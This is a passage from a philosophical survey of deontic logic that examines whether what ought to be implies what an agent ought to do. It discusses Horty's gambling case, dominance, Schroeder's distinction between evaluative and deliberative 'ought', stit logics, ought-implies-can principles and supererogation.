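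### The bookmaker's loss

Bartha accepts Horty's conclusion but notices a flaw in the example. Horty's theory is utilitarian and assigns each history one value, which is supposed to be the same for everybody. But if Ruth wins five dollars, the bookmaker loses five. If we count the bookmaker's money equally, and assume that small sums matter to both in proportion to their size, then all the outcomes are equally good. It is then false that it ought to be that Ruth gambles, because refraining also leads to a best history. Neither action dominates the other, so on Horty's account Ruth has no duty to gamble either. The two oughts agree, so the example is no longer a counterexample.

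Bartha repairs the case by replacing the bet with a decision whether to ban or allow a line of research. The research might benefit everyone, for instance by producing cheap energy, but it might also lead to a nuclear disaster. Suppose the benefit is worth 100, the disaster −100 and a ban 0. The only best history is one in which the research goes ahead and succeeds, so the identity thesis implies that the person deciding ought to allow it. Nobody's loss cancels the gain, and because the research could end in disaster, a duty to allow it is at least as hard to believe in as Ruth's duty to gamble.

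The repaired case counts against the identity thesis, but it is less favourable to the dominance ought. If the disaster were worth −1,000,000, allowing the research would still not dominate banning it, but banning it would not dominate allowing it either, because the research might succeed. On Horty's account, there is therefore no duty to ban the research, however terrible the disaster. A more cautious rule, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, would require a ban. One can agree with Horty that there is no duty to allow the research without accepting his explanation.

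### Whether it ought to be that Ruth gambles

The gambling case refutes the identity thesis only if it is true that it ought to be that Ruth gambles (step 4) and false that she ought to gamble (step 5). Most of the discussion concerns step 5, but McNamara questions step 4. Horty's ought-to-be obeys inheritance, so whatever a best outcome requires also ought to be. McNamara complains that Horty does not discuss this controversial principle, and argues that if it fails, Horty's pivotal use of the gambling case is in doubt.

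The logician Lou Goble gives the usual truth condition: O A is true when A is true in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. Ruth gambles in h1 and in every history as good as h1, so it ought to be that she gambles. The condition validates inheritance, because a world that meets the condition for "Ruth gambles and wins" also meets it for "Ruth gambles".

In *On the semantics and logic of obligation* (1985), the philosopher Frank Jackson proposes that, roughly, it ought to be that A when things would be better if A were the case than if it were not. Goble has also developed a logic for an ought of this comparative kind. On this approach, whether it ought to be that A depends on what would actually happen with and without A, not on whether A holds in the best worlds.

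Suppose that the coin would land tails if Ruth gambled, and compare two claims:

- It ought to be that Ruth gambles and wins. If she gambled and won, she would have ten dollars. If it were not the case that she gambled and won, she would have five at most. The claim is true.
- It ought to be that Ruth gambles. If she gambled, she would lose and have nothing. If she did not, she would have five dollars. The claim is false.

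Ruth's gambling and winning entails that she gambles, so this is a counterexample to inheritance. Inheritance fails on Jackson's semantics because the two claims involve different comparisons. When we suppose that Ruth gambles and wins, we suppose that the coin lands heads. When we suppose only that she gambles, we have to leave the coin as it would be. The argument from the best outcome then can't get from step 2 to step 4, and no true ought-to-be judgment conflicts with Ruth's having no duty to gamble.

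Rejecting inheritance has a drawback. If a nurse ought to give a patient the right dose of a drug, then surely she ought to give the patient the drug, even though she could give it wrongly. Inheritance explains why this follows. On Jackson's semantics it does not follow, and if the nurse would give a lethal dose, it is false that it ought to be that she gives the drug. Jackson can reply that this is the right result, since the patient would be better off if she did not give it. But the nurse can give the right dose, so the reply seems to excuse her from a duty because she would carry it out badly.

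McNamara's objection still seems to me to weaken Horty's argument. A friend watching Ruth might well say that it would be best if she gambled and won, but would be less likely to say simply that it ought to be that she gambles. We accept the second claim mainly because inheritance lets us derive it from the first. So Horty has shown that the identity thesis is false if the usual semantics for ought-to-be is correct. This is a serious result because many deontic logicians accepted both the thesis and the semantics, but it does not refute the thesis on every understanding of what ought to be.

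The five steps fail whichever side is right in the dispute over inheritance. They fail at step 5 if Horty is right about ought-to-be, and at step 4 if Jackson is right. Jackson's semantics could support only the identity thesis.

### Whether Ruth ought to gamble if she would win

One could also resist the counterexample by saying that Ruth does have a duty to gamble, at least when the coin would land heads. McNamara compares the gambling case with a passage in Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can*, and Feldman's theory allows this reply. On that theory, Ruth ought to do whatever she does in the best worlds she can reach. Suppose she can reach only the worlds that would result if she took one of her available actions. If the coin would land heads, those worlds are h1 and h3, and she ought to gamble. If it would land tails, they are h2 and h3, and she ought to keep her money.

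People do sometimes talk this way. If Ruth keeps her five dollars and then sees the coin land heads, she may well say that she should have gambled. Feldman could explain why that claim seemed false before the toss by pointing out that Ruth didn't know how the coin would land. The claim that she had no duty to gamble would then be about what she ought to do given her evidence, not given all the facts.

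This reply requires a fact about how the coin would land. If the toss takes place whether or not Ruth bets, and the coin lands heads, it seems true that she would have won if she had bet. But if the croupier tosses the coin only when somebody bets, and Ruth refrains, it is harder to see what could make it true that the coin would have landed heads. Horty's framework adds another difficulty. In it, a statement about how the coin will land is neither true nor false at the moment of choice, so we could not say then that Ruth ought to gamble because she will win. McNamara calls this view of the future controversial and notes that Horty's book does not defend it, so Feldman is free to reject it.

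Even if Feldman is right, the original inference fails because it starts from the best outcome still possible. When the coin would land tails, Ruth ought to keep her money, even though winning is still possible in the sense that she wins in some history that runs through the present moment. To reach the right conclusion, the argument would have to start instead from the best outcome that would actually result from one of her actions, which Ruth is seldom in a position to know.

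### Whether dominance yields too few duties

The most familiar way to compare gambling with refraining is by expected value, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to McNamara, Horty does not use it because he thinks probabilities of outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially where they involve what agents will choose. He is interested in what decision theorists call choice under uncertainty, where the agent has no probabilities to rely on, rather than choice under risk, where she has them.

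This is a reasonable restriction if the outcome depends on the decision of a stranger the agent knows nothing about. It is less reasonable for a coin toss. If Ruth knows that the coin is almost certain to land heads, or tails, this seems relevant to what she ought to do, but it doesn't affect which action dominates. Very small changes in value, however, can make too much difference. Suppose that her aunt offers slightly less, so that Ruth would have 9.99 dollars if she refrained. Gambling successfully is now one cent better than refraining. Refraining no longer dominates gambling, so Ruth's duty to refrain disappears, although the case for refraining is hardly any weaker. The identity thesis is even less plausible here, because it now implies that she ought to gamble.

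McNamara objects that dominance leaves people with too few duties, even in ordinary cases without numerical probabilities. Suppose you have an obligation to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. You will go through many intersections, and at each of them another driver could run a red light and kill you. Only staying at home rules this out. So driving does not dominate staying at home, and on Horty's account you have no obligation to see to it that you keep the appointment.

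Suppose keeping the appointment is worth 10, staying at home 0, and dying on the way −1000. If the other drivers stop at the lights, driving is better than staying at home. If one of them doesn't, staying at home is better. Both actions are therefore undominated, and only driving gets you to the appointment. Many obligations have this structure, since another person could nearly always turn an attempt to fulfil them into a disaster.

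Two requirements cause the trouble. One is that driving must dominate staying at home. The other, which comes from the definition of agency, is that you can have a duty to see to it that you keep the appointment only if some action of yours guarantees it. Suppose nobody would be hurt, but another driver could block the road. Driving might then dominate staying at home, because at worst you would be no worse off for having tried. You would have a duty to drive, but still no duty to see to it that you arrive. That seems acceptable if we regard the duty to keep an appointment as a duty to do your part. The dominance requirement is harder to defend, because in McNamara's case it removes even the duty to set out.

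A defender of dominance could try to exclude the dangerous driver from the comparison. Bentzen's thesis develops deontic operators based on repeatedly removing dominated actions, and a similar procedure would help here. Suppose that running the light makes no difference to anyone if you stay at home. Then stopping dominates running the light for the other driver, because the outcome is 10 instead of −1000 if you drive, and 0 either way if you don't. If we remove running the light, the only remaining possibility is that the other driver stops. Driving is then better than staying at home, so you ought to drive after all.

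The procedure assumes that other people will do what they ought to do, or at least that you may act as if they will. That is reasonable for most drivers, but not for one you can see approaching the intersection too fast to stop. The procedure also doesn't exclude the risk from black ice, because ice is not an agent with dominated actions to remove. Yet you can have a duty to drive to an appointment in winter despite a slight chance of a fatal skid, and it would be odd if your duties depended so heavily on whether the danger came from ice or from other drivers.

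McNamara does not conclude that expected value is the answer. He grants that Horty may be right about what would be reasonable if we had only the information in Horty's models. But people drive to appointments without calculating probabilities, and they still treat a collision as too unlikely to release them from their obligation. McNamara thinks they must be relying on something more than dominance, or on something else altogether. Until we know what it is, he argues, we cannot tell whether a theory of it would build on Horty's account or bypass it.

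## The view that judging outcomes and directing agents are different things

Horty's objection to step 5 does not apply when an agent acts alone and each of her actions has a single outcome. Other philosophers think step 5 needs more support even then, because the first four steps evaluate states of affairs and the fifth directs a person. "There ought to be no childhood disease" may be true without directing anyone to do anything, whereas "You ought to keep that promise" directs you to keep it.

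Peter Geach held an extreme version of this view. *Ought and agency* (Skibra 2022) quotes a 1982 article in which he argued that an obligation is always somebody's, and that we only confuse ourselves if we ask whether a situation involving that person ought to be. He preferred the notation of von Wright's original system, in which O attaches to letters for kinds of action and not to whole sentences. According to *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (Schroeder 2010), Geach thought that "ought" is used only for people's obligations, and that apparent evaluations are abbreviated claims about what people ought to do. This is hard to believe, since we can be sure that there ought to be no childhood disease without having any idea whose obligation we are abbreviating. Most of the philosophers who followed Geach accepted that "ought" can be used both to evaluate situations and to state people's obligations,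 and asked how the two uses differ.

Schroeder's main example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and now has kidney disease. Larry deserves to win the lottery, so in the evaluative sense he ought to win it. But if he asked you what he ought to do, you would not answer "win the lottery". Schroeder calls the ought that Larry is asking about deliberative, and describes five hallmarks of it. Knowing what you ought to do in this sense settles what it is advisable for you to do and closes your deliberation. You must be able to do it, and you are accountable if you don't. The deliberative ought is also closer to obligation than the evaluative ought is, although it isn't the same as obligation, because obligations can conflict and people ought to do many things they have no obligation to do.

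Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, add that the evaluation does not even imply that Larry has most reason to buy a ticket, since his chance of winning would be tiny. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning, so the five steps would imply that he ought to buy one. In this respect the example resembles Ruth's gamble, and a follower of Horty can explain it without distinguishing two kinds of ought. The example also uses a different standard, since Larry ought to win because he deserves to, whereas step 1 concerns the outcome that is best overall. This difference partly explains the gap between "Larry ought to win" and "Larry ought to do something about it".

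Suppose we remove both complications, so that an agent can ensure the best outcome overall and knows it. Someone who separates the two kinds of judgment can accept that the agent ought to ensure that outcome, but holds that this doesn't follow from the evaluation alone. Moore's later view is similar, since it no longer makes the duty to produce the best consequences a tautology. On this view, step 5 needs a premise that connects the evaluation to the agent, and that premise may be true or false.

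### Whether "ought" has two meanings

Schroeder thinks that the difference shows up in grammar. "Bill seems to kiss Lucy" means that it seems that Bill kisses Lucy. Linguists call "seem" a raising verb, because its subject comes up from the clause below it and the verb really applies to the whole proposition. "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" is different, because Bill does the wanting as well as the kissing. "Want" is a control verb, and it relates its subject to something. Schroeder argues that the evaluative "ought" behaves like "seem" and the deliberative "ought" like "want". He applies four tests that linguists use to tell the two kinds of verb apart:

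| Test | "Seem" | "Want" | "Ought", according to Schroeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn "kiss Lucy" into the passive | "Lucy seems to be kissed by Bill" means the same as the active sentence | "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill" means something else | The passive sentence cannot serve as advice to Bill |
| Use an empty subject | "There seemed to be world peace" is fine | "There wanted to be world peace" is not | Fine, but only as an evaluation |
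| Split an idiom | "All hell seemed to break loose" is fine | "All hell wanted to break loose" is not | Fine, but only as an evaluation |
| Use a subject that is not an agent | "The meeting seemed to start at noon" is fine | "The meeting wanted to start at noon" is not | Fine, but only as an evaluation |

The passive test uses Geach's old point about John and Tom as linguistic evidence. Schroeder grants that "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" can mean the same. He imagines a film about two unlucky lovers who never meet. A viewer could use either sentence to say that they belong together. But only the first sentence can also be read as advice to Bill that he is accountable for following.

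He also argues that the two oughts obey different logical rules. Suppose a bomber pilot can shorten a war by destroying an ammunition factory, but any bomb that destroys the factory will also destroy a school. If it ought to be that he drops a bomb that destroys the factory, then by inheritance it ought to be that he drops a bomb that destroys the school. Schroeder accepts this as an evaluation but denies that the pilot ought, in the deliberative sense, to drop a bomb that destroys the school. Destroying the school is a side effect, not a means, so you should not advise the pilot to do it, and he should not come to intend it.

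If Schroeder is right, this is a counterexample to the identity thesis that does not involve chance. It is less clear than Ruth's gamble. A defender of the thesis could say that "drop a bomb that destroys the school" sounds like bad advice only because it suggests that destroying the school is the aim. If the pilot ought to drop that bomb and knows what it will do, it is hard to see why it would be false that he ought to drop a bomb that destroys the school. Schroeder also accepts that the deliberative ought may pass from an end to the necessary means. The woman's turning round is a means, so his example does not affect the inference from the scans to the turning round.

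Bernard Williams used "Someone ought to tell the boss" to argue that "ought" has a single meaning. The sentence may mean that it ought to be that someone or other tells the boss, or that a particular person ought to tell the boss. Williams thought that these readings differ only in whether "someone" or "ought" comes first in the logical form, so the same "ought" appears in both. Schroeder replies that this begs the question, because the second reading might itself be ambiguous between evaluating that person's telling the boss and directing him to do it. According to Skibra, who relies on Broome, Williams later rejected his conclusion in an unpublished lecture.

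### One meaning with different alternatives

In *‘Ought’ and Control* (2012), Chrisman objects to the common assumption among ethical theorists that "ought" means roughly "has an obligation", and rejects the claim that the "ought" of obligation is a control verb. Finlay and Snedegar report two of his tests. Control verbs yield nouns such as "wanter" and "trier" and allow constructions such as "it was wanted", but nobody says "oughter" or "it was oughted". These tests seem weak, because "ought" lacks most of the usual forms of English verbs, whatever it means. Chrisman's examples about advice are more troubling for Schroeder. A host can use "Invitations ought to go out by post" to tell an assistant what to do, although invitations are not agents. Schroeder would presumably say that this sentence evaluates a state of affairs and bears on the assistant's decision only indirectly. But if the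 assistant had asked what to do, this answer would seem to settle the question.

Ralph Wedgwood agrees that the deliberative "ought" is distinct and involves an agent, but thinks that it still applies to a whole proposition. When a group is deciding together and somebody says "Someone ought to inform the manager", Wedgwood takes the group to be the agent of this "ought", even though the sentence does not mention it. Broome also thinks that the deliberative "ought" relates an agent to a proposition. Schroeder objects that an agent could then stand in this relation to any proposition. "You ought to exercise daily" makes sense, but "you ought that I exercise daily" doesn't seem to. Klimczyk (2017), in *‘Ought’, Agents and Ambiguity That Matters*, reports that Broome and Wedgwood both took this criticism seriously.

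Finlay and Snedegar try to explain Schroeder's evidence with one "ought" that always applies to a proposition. On their account, saying that something ought to be compares it with a set of alternatives supplied by the context. Stressing "Bill" in "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" suggests that Bill's kissing her is better than Tom's or Jack's kissing her. Stressing "kiss" suggests that it is better than Bill's shaking her hand or saying goodnight. Only the second set consists of options that Bill can choose between, so only the second comparison can settle his deliberation. A sentence has a deliberative reading for an agent only if the alternatives are options in that agent's power, so "ought" trivially implies "can" on such a reading.

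Finlay and Snedegar explain the passive sentence by how people normally talk. Speakers tend to use the shortest sentence that will do, so a longer one signals that they have some special reason for it. For example, "Bill got the car to stop" suggests that he didn't just use the brakes. Similarly, "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" moves attention away from Bill's choice and towards the question of who kisses Lucy. But this effect is not a rule of grammar, and they think a suitable context can cancel it. In their example, a dating show host reveals which contestant has to kiss Lucy by announcing "Lucy ought to be kissed by ... Bill!", and the sentence seems to state Bill's obligation.

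This account does not justify step 5. In step 2, the alternatives are ways the morning could go, which differ partly in things the woman doesn't control, such as the traffic. In step 5, the alternatives are turning round and driving on. The best of the possible mornings can start with turning round even if turning round is not the better of her two options. So someone who thinks "ought" has one meaning can still reject the inference because the alternatives change between the steps, while someone who thinks it has two meanings can accept the inference by adding Moore's principle as a substantive claim about how they are related. The linguistic dispute affects how we should describe the gap between the steps, but neither side has to deny that the gap exists.

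### Agency in the sentence under "ought"

Horty's formal version of the identity thesis suggests another way to keep a single "ought". The evaluation has the form O A and the directive has the form O[agent stit: A], so they differ in the sentence to which "ought" applies, which philosophers of language call the prejacent. Schroeder calls this explanation the agency-in-the-prejacent theory. "Larry wins the lottery" may report something that happens to Larry or something that he does. On the second reading, "Larry ought to win" means that it ought to be that Larry sees to it that he wins, which is false unless he is able to do so.

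Schroeder objects that the theory puts the ambiguity in the wrong place. "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" and "Larry seemed to win the lottery" contain the same prejacent, so they should have the same two readings, and he thinks they don't. The theory also can't explain the passive test, because Bill does the kissing in both "Lucy is kissed by Bill" and "Bill kisses Lucy". Klimczyk defends the theory by arguing that Schroeder has looked for the wrong ambiguity. In her view, the distinction that matters for an agent's deliberation is between having to do the thing herself and being allowed to leave an essential part of it to others. "Kate ought to write the report" can be ambiguous in this way even though writing a report is not something that merely happens to a person.

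Skibra doubts some of Schroeder's evidence and thinks the theory fails. He agrees with Chrisman and the philosophers Bronfman and Dowell that "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" can direct Larry in some contexts, such as when he can fix the draw. Bronfman and Dowell's *The Language of Reasons and Ought* (2014) also defends Angelika Kratzer's standard linguistic treatment of "ought" against Schroeder's ambiguity theory and two other rivals. Skibra's own objection is that the theory requires the verb to change its meaning. "Win" would need one sense in which its subject is an agent and another in which the subject only undergoes something. But a verb's meaning usually varies with its object, as in winning a race and winning someone's heart, and not with its subject. The special sense of "win" would also appear only under words like "ought". If it never appears elsewhere, something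 in the context is more likely to be producing the agentive reading.

Skibra's alternative, the Coercion View, relies on the fact that hearers often reinterpret a phrase to fit the words around it. They also supply what a sentence leaves out, as when they take "It's raining" to be about a particular place. Skibra argues that an operation can similarly add an agent to the clause under "ought", beyond what the verb itself requires. The result has the form "ought: agent x: A", which is very close to the logicians' O[agent stit: A]. So he keeps their structure but explains differently how English sentences come to have it.

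Agency, as Skibra understands it, requires more than guaranteeing a result. Suppose that Tom ought to kiss Bill, but resolving to do it makes him so nervous that he stumbles and lands on Bill mouth first. Their lips meet because of Tom's intention, yet he has not done what he ought to do, at least if the "ought" called for an action of his. The stit operator depends only on which histories an action leaves open, not on how the result comes about, so a logic of duty based on it will count some accidents as compliance if the agent's choice made them inevitable.

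### Obligations that belong to a person

Some obligations seem to fall between an evaluation and a directive to act. For example, a landlord, rather than his tenant, has an obligation that the boiler in a flat be safe, but it doesn't matter whether he inspects it himself, pays someone to do it, or has a brother who does it for nothing. Broome's distinction between owned and unowned oughts allows for such obligations. The ought in "Alison ought to get a sun hat" belongs to Alison, whereas the ought in "Alex ought to get a severe punishment" does not belong to Alex. Skibra notes that Broome does not make control over an action essential to owning an ought.

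The same idea appears in deontic logic. Krogh and Herrestad's "Getting Personal" (1996) discusses the relation between personal and impersonal obligation. McNamara's *Agential Obligation as Non-Agential Personal Obligation plus Agency* (2004) treats "the agent is obligated to be such that p" as the basic form, where p need not describe an action, and defines an obligation to act by adding a separate operator for agency. Nuel Belnap had provisionally defended the opposite view, that only statements about what the agent does can follow "is obligated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McNamara's objection that people are sometimes obligated to be a certain way, for example to be in their office.

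We now have three forms, where the identity thesis had two: A ought to be, it ought to be for a particular agent that A, and it ought to be for her that she sees to it that A. The second form lets us answer Schroeder's complaint about Broome and Wedgwood. "You ought that I exercise daily" is not English, but it would mean that my exercising daily is your responsibility, which may well be true if you are my physiotherapist. The second form also helps with duties that need someone else's cooperation, such as Fred's duty to dance with Ginger or to sell her his car. Stit logic could not represent these duties because no action of Fred's guarantees the dance or the sale, but it can still be true that it ought to be for Fred that the sale takes place.

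Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon, in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, build stit logics in which this middle form is basic. They replace Horty's numerical values with a set of ideal histories for each agent, and it ought to be for the agent that A when A holds in all of them. Suppose h1, in which Albert gives his best and wins, is the only ideal history for Albert. Then it ought to be for Albert that he wins, but it is false that it ought to be for him that he sees to it that he wins, because his best effort also leaves open h2, in which he loses.

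The two claims become equivalent if we add the condition that whenever a history is ideal for an agent, so is every other history that the same action leaves open. If h1 is ideal for Albert, h2 must then be ideal too. It no longer ought to be for Albert that he wins, because he loses in h2, but it still ought to be for him that he gives his best. If we also require that every agent has some ideal history and that all ideal histories are still possible, the resulting logic is the same as that of Horty's dominance ought. This is because an agent's dominance duties consist in what holds in every history that any undominated action leaves open, so we can treat those histories as the ideal ones. For Ruth, who may gamble or refrain, all three histories would be ideal.

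This makes the separation between judging outcomes and directing agents look less deep. Formally, a directive can be an evaluation from one agent's standpoint, as long as it is an approval or disapproval of whole actions and doesn't single out their lucky results. On this view, the five steps go wrong because step 1 uses a standard that is no particular agent's and that separates good luck from bad.

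Separate standards also allow what one person ought to do to conflict with what another ought to do. Schroeder reports a case of Broome's in which Father Murphy's job is to baptise everyone in the parish who needs it. Colleen needs it, but it would be better for her if the holier Father O'Grady did it. Plausibly, Father Murphy ought to baptise Colleen, and Colleen ought to see to it that Father O'Grady does so instead. A single ranking of histories cannot support both claims, since in no history do both people do what they ought. If each person has their own ideals, the claims are at least consistent.

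They stop being consistent if everyone must be able to guarantee what he or she ought to bring about. Father Murphy would need an action that ensures he baptises Colleen, and Colleen would need one that ensures he doesn't. The independence of agents rules out both actions being available. One way out is to say that Father Murphy's duty to act is only to offer baptism, and that the baptism itself is his responsibility in the landlord's sense.

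### What ability shows

A common view is that "ought" implies "can" when it directs an agent but not when it evaluates an outcome. Moore discussed this idea, as did Lloyd Humberstone in "Two Sorts of 'Ought's" (1971). McNamara's example shows why ability matters only to the first kind of "ought", since it ought not to be that children starve even when it is too late for anyone to have a duty to prevent it. Horty's ought-to-be could not express that evaluation, but van Berkel and Lyon's basic logic can express evaluations of this kind because it allows an agent's ideal histories to lie outside the present moment.

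This difference is real, but it does not require two meanings of "ought" or refute the identity thesis. The thesis puts the agent's agency inside what is evaluated, so it already implies that she is able to see to whatever she ought to see to. Schroeder concedes that the agency-in-the-prejacent theory gets this right. So when the truth of an "ought" sentence depends on ability, we learn that the sentence involves someone's agency, but not which part of the sentence the agency comes from.

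The word "can" needs as much care as "ought". Two versions of "ought implies can" came up earlier, one requiring actual possibility and the other ability. Van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten in all, and six of them are the building blocks. If it ought to be for an agent i that A, then:

| Reading of "can" | What must be true | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It is not also true that it ought to be for i that not-A | |
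| Actual possibility | A holds in some history still possible | ◇A |
| Ability | Some action open to i guarantees A | ◇[i stit: A] |
| Violability | A fails in some history still possible | ◇not-A |
| Refraining | i can see to it that i does not see to it that A | ◇[i stit: not-[i stit: A]] |
| Control | i can guarantee A and can also guarantee not-A | ◇[i stit: A] and ◇[i stit: not-A] |

Whether someone has a duty can depend on which condition we place on duties. If you are tied to a chair, an obligation to open the window may be consistent, but it fails the test of actual possibility because you cannot open it. Violability, the requirement that a duty can be breached, rules out Albert's empty duty to see to it that two and two make four. Requiring control, the ability to guarantee either outcome, is too strict. A lifeguard can guarantee that a drowning child is saved if he swims out, but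 he cannot guarantee that she drowns if he stays on the beach, because another swimmer may reach her. It would be absurd to release him from his duty because he lacks this control. He does satisfy the principle about refraining, since he can stay on the beach and so not see to it that she is saved.

Two of the remaining principles combine these conditions, and two replace the claim that the agent can do what she ought to do with the claim that she ought to be able to do it. Van Berkel and Lyon associate the latter approach with the logician Jaakko Hintikka. On this approach, a man who has gambled away the money he owes still ought to repay it, although he cannot, and it follows only that he ought to be able to repay it. This seems closer to how creditors think than the ability principle does. But if he asks what to do this afternoon, telling him to repay the debt is no more useful than telling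 Larry to win the lottery, so the weaker principle does not suit an ought that is meant to settle what to do.

Some of the ten principles entail others. The principle that duties require ability entails that duties are consistent and actually possible. But it neither entails nor follows from the principle that people ought to be able to do what they ought to do.

### From an ought-to-be to a particular person

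Suppose that a tree has fallen across a lane, and it ought to be that somebody clears it. Nothing so far says who has the duty. A road worker may have it because clearing lanes is his job. A neighbour may have it because she promised the council to do it. A farmer may have it because he owns a tractor and a chainsaw, and a lorry driver because he knocked the tree down. Each of these reasons relies on a principle that takes us from what ought to be, together with a fact about a person, to what that person ought to do. (Sometimes the duty seems to fall on everyone together and on no one in particular, which raises problems of its own.)

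Roles and promises can create duties as well as assign an existing ought-to-be to someone. If the neighbour promised to clear the tree on Tuesday, she ought to do it on Tuesday, even if Wednesday would have been slightly better for everyone. Father Murphy's job gives him a reason to baptise Colleen even though she would do better with another priest. These duties can therefore arise without anything like step 2, and a theory that derives every duty from the best outcome has to explain why keeping promises and doing one's job so often take priority over a better outcome.

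Capacity is different, because the farmer has no duty to move the tree if he cannot, but being able to move it does not show that he has one, especially if several others could do it as easily. Capacity seems enough only in special cases, such as when one person alone can prevent a great harm with little sacrifice. The maximising view treats these special cases as the general rule. On Feldman's version, what you ought to do depends only on which of the worlds you can reach are best, so your capacities determine which evaluations become your duties. The farmer ought to clear the lane if that would be best overall, and who knocked the tree down matters only insofar as it affects how good the outcomes are.

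Many people would say instead that the driver ought to clear the lane, even if he would take longer. The disagreement is about whether being able to produce the best outcome is enough to make producing it your duty. It is not about chance, since we can suppose that either man is certain to succeed. Nor is it about which outcome is best, since someone who gives the duty to the driver can agree that it would be better if the farmer cleared the lane.

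People can also take on an ought that nobody has assigned to them. A cyclist might stop and start dragging branches off the lane. *‘Ought’, Ownership and Personal Obligation* argues that when we don't know who is under a requirement, a person who adopts it does not obviously become its real owner. That seems right about the cyclist, who could ride on without failing in a duty of her own. The argument would be different if others had stopped looking for help because she had begun, but their reliance on her would be a new fact about her, separate from the judgment that the lane ought to be clear.

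In the morning drive, several of these relations pick out the same person. The woman is the patient's daughter, she agreed to take him, and she is driving. It is easy to miss that step 5 uses any of these relations, because nobody else in the car could turn it round.

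## The view that the best may be optional or even wrong

People who think the lorry driver has a duty to clear the lane, although it would be better if the farmer did it, reject Moore's maximising premise. Critics can grant that the agent knows what each of her actions will lead to and can ensure the best outcome. Some say she may still choose something else, because the best outcome would require her to sacrifice more than duty demands. Others say she must sometimes avoid the best outcome, because she could bring it about only by wronging someone. A few doubt that "the best outcome" has a definite meaning before we have settled what morality requires.

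### Going beyond duty

The modern debate about optional good deeds began, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Urmson complained that moral philosophers usually had only three categories for actions: duties, wrong actions, and permissible actions with no moral worth. He thought that some actions fit none of these, such as a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, or a doctor volunteering to work in a city struck by plague. Pybus (1982), in a paper also called "Saints and Heroes", summarises Urmson's argument that these actions are not duties, because we could not tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same, or reproach doctors who stay away from such cities. But calling the actions permissible is inadequate, because the people who perform them deserve moral praise.

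Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, from a Latin word for paying out more than is due. They resemble Meinong's meritorious actions. If Urmson is right, an action that brings about the best outcome may not be a duty, even in a very simple case. Suppose the soldier knows that the grenade will kill five people unless he covers it, in which case it will kill only him. He can ensure the best outcome by covering it, but on Urmson's view he has no duty to do so.

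Pybus herself denies that there are supererogatory acts. Maximisers who agree with her can explain our reluctance to criticise the other soldiers by separating wrongness from blame. They can say that a soldier who takes cover acts wrongly, but that the sacrifice required is so great that it would be pointless or cruel to blame him. This explains why we do not criticise him afterwards, but it is less convincing about what people may say beforehand, when blame is not yet an issue. If covering the grenade were a duty, a comrade who told the soldier that he must do it would be speaking the truth, yet what the comrade says seems false.

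### Good enough, or just better and worse

Michael Slote proposed keeping the ranking of outcomes but lowering the standard for duty. On his view, called satisficing consequentialism, an action is permissible if its outcome is good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside and gives them a free room for the night, without checking whether a slightly better one is empty. On Slote's view, the manager has done enough, although he could have done a little more good with hardly any effort.

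However, an agent can also reach a good enough outcome by making things worse. Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that every one permits agents to bring about a lesser outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose ten patients will recover if a nurse does nothing, and nine recoveries would count as good enough. She could then switch off one patient's ventilator, for no reason, and the outcome would still meet the standard. The hotel manager's choice seems innocent partly because he is helping people, and a standard based only on the quality of the outcome cannot take this into account.

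Some satisficers respond that people may fall short of the best only to avoid a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this also fails, partly because refraining from harm can be a sacrifice too. If the nurse would inherit money from the patient, leaving the ventilator on costs her the money.

Alastair Norcross argues that actions can be ranked from better to worse, but that no point in the ranking separates right from wrong. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), he points out that utilitarians make rightness depend on how much good an action produces compared with its alternatives. Since that is a matter of degree, he asks why rightness should not be one too. His *Morality by degrees* (2020) describes a morality with reasons but no demands. On this view, people may still find it useful to call actions "right" or "permissible", because simple commands are easier to follow, but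 what those words refer to varies with the context.

A scalar utilitarian accepts that the soldier would do better to cover the grenade and has most reason to do so. She rejects step 5 because she thinks no action is fundamentally a duty. *Degrees and Demands*, a discussion of Norcross's book, summarises his main argument: it would be arbitrary to call the second-best action wrong when it is only slightly worse than the best, and any lower cut-off a satisficer might choose would be arbitrary too. *Is Norcross Right about Right* finds his arguments against maximising and satisficing accounts of rightness unpersuasive. A maximiser can at least say that the top of a ranking is not an arbitrary place to draw a line, since the ranking itself marks it out, but this does not show that there is a line to draw.

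It is also doubtful that these views make morality easier to live with. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is less demanding than the maximising version. This has some plausibility for scalar consequentialism, since if the soldier has overwhelming moral reason to cover the grenade, he may not be much relieved to learn that he has no obligation to do so.

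### A logic of doing well enough

In standard deontic logic, if the acceptable worlds are the best ones, a person who does anything less than the best fails to do what ought to be done. McNamara has developed a logic he calls Doing Well Enough, in which acceptable worlds can differ in value. He extends it in a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues. Suppose you have to give a colleague some delicate information. You can do so by email, by phone or in person, and each way is better than the one before it. All three are acceptable, and saying nothing is not. We can then separate four statuses:

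| Status | When A has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | A holds in every acceptable world | You give her the information |
| Part of the least you can do | A holds in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds | You send an email |
| What you ought to do | A holds in all the highest-ranked acceptable worlds | You tell her in person |
| Beyond the call of duty | A holds in some acceptable world, but in none of the lowest-ranked ones | You phone her or tell her in person |

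McNamara uses "ought" for the best of the acceptable options and distinguishes it from "must". This fits ordinary advice, since it makes sense to say "You ought to tell her in person, but you don't have to." The distinction may also save part of the five-step argument. From the fact that an outcome is best, it may be legitimate to conclude that the agent ought to bring it about, but not that she must. Urmson's soldiers would then be a problem only if step 5 is read as stating a duty.

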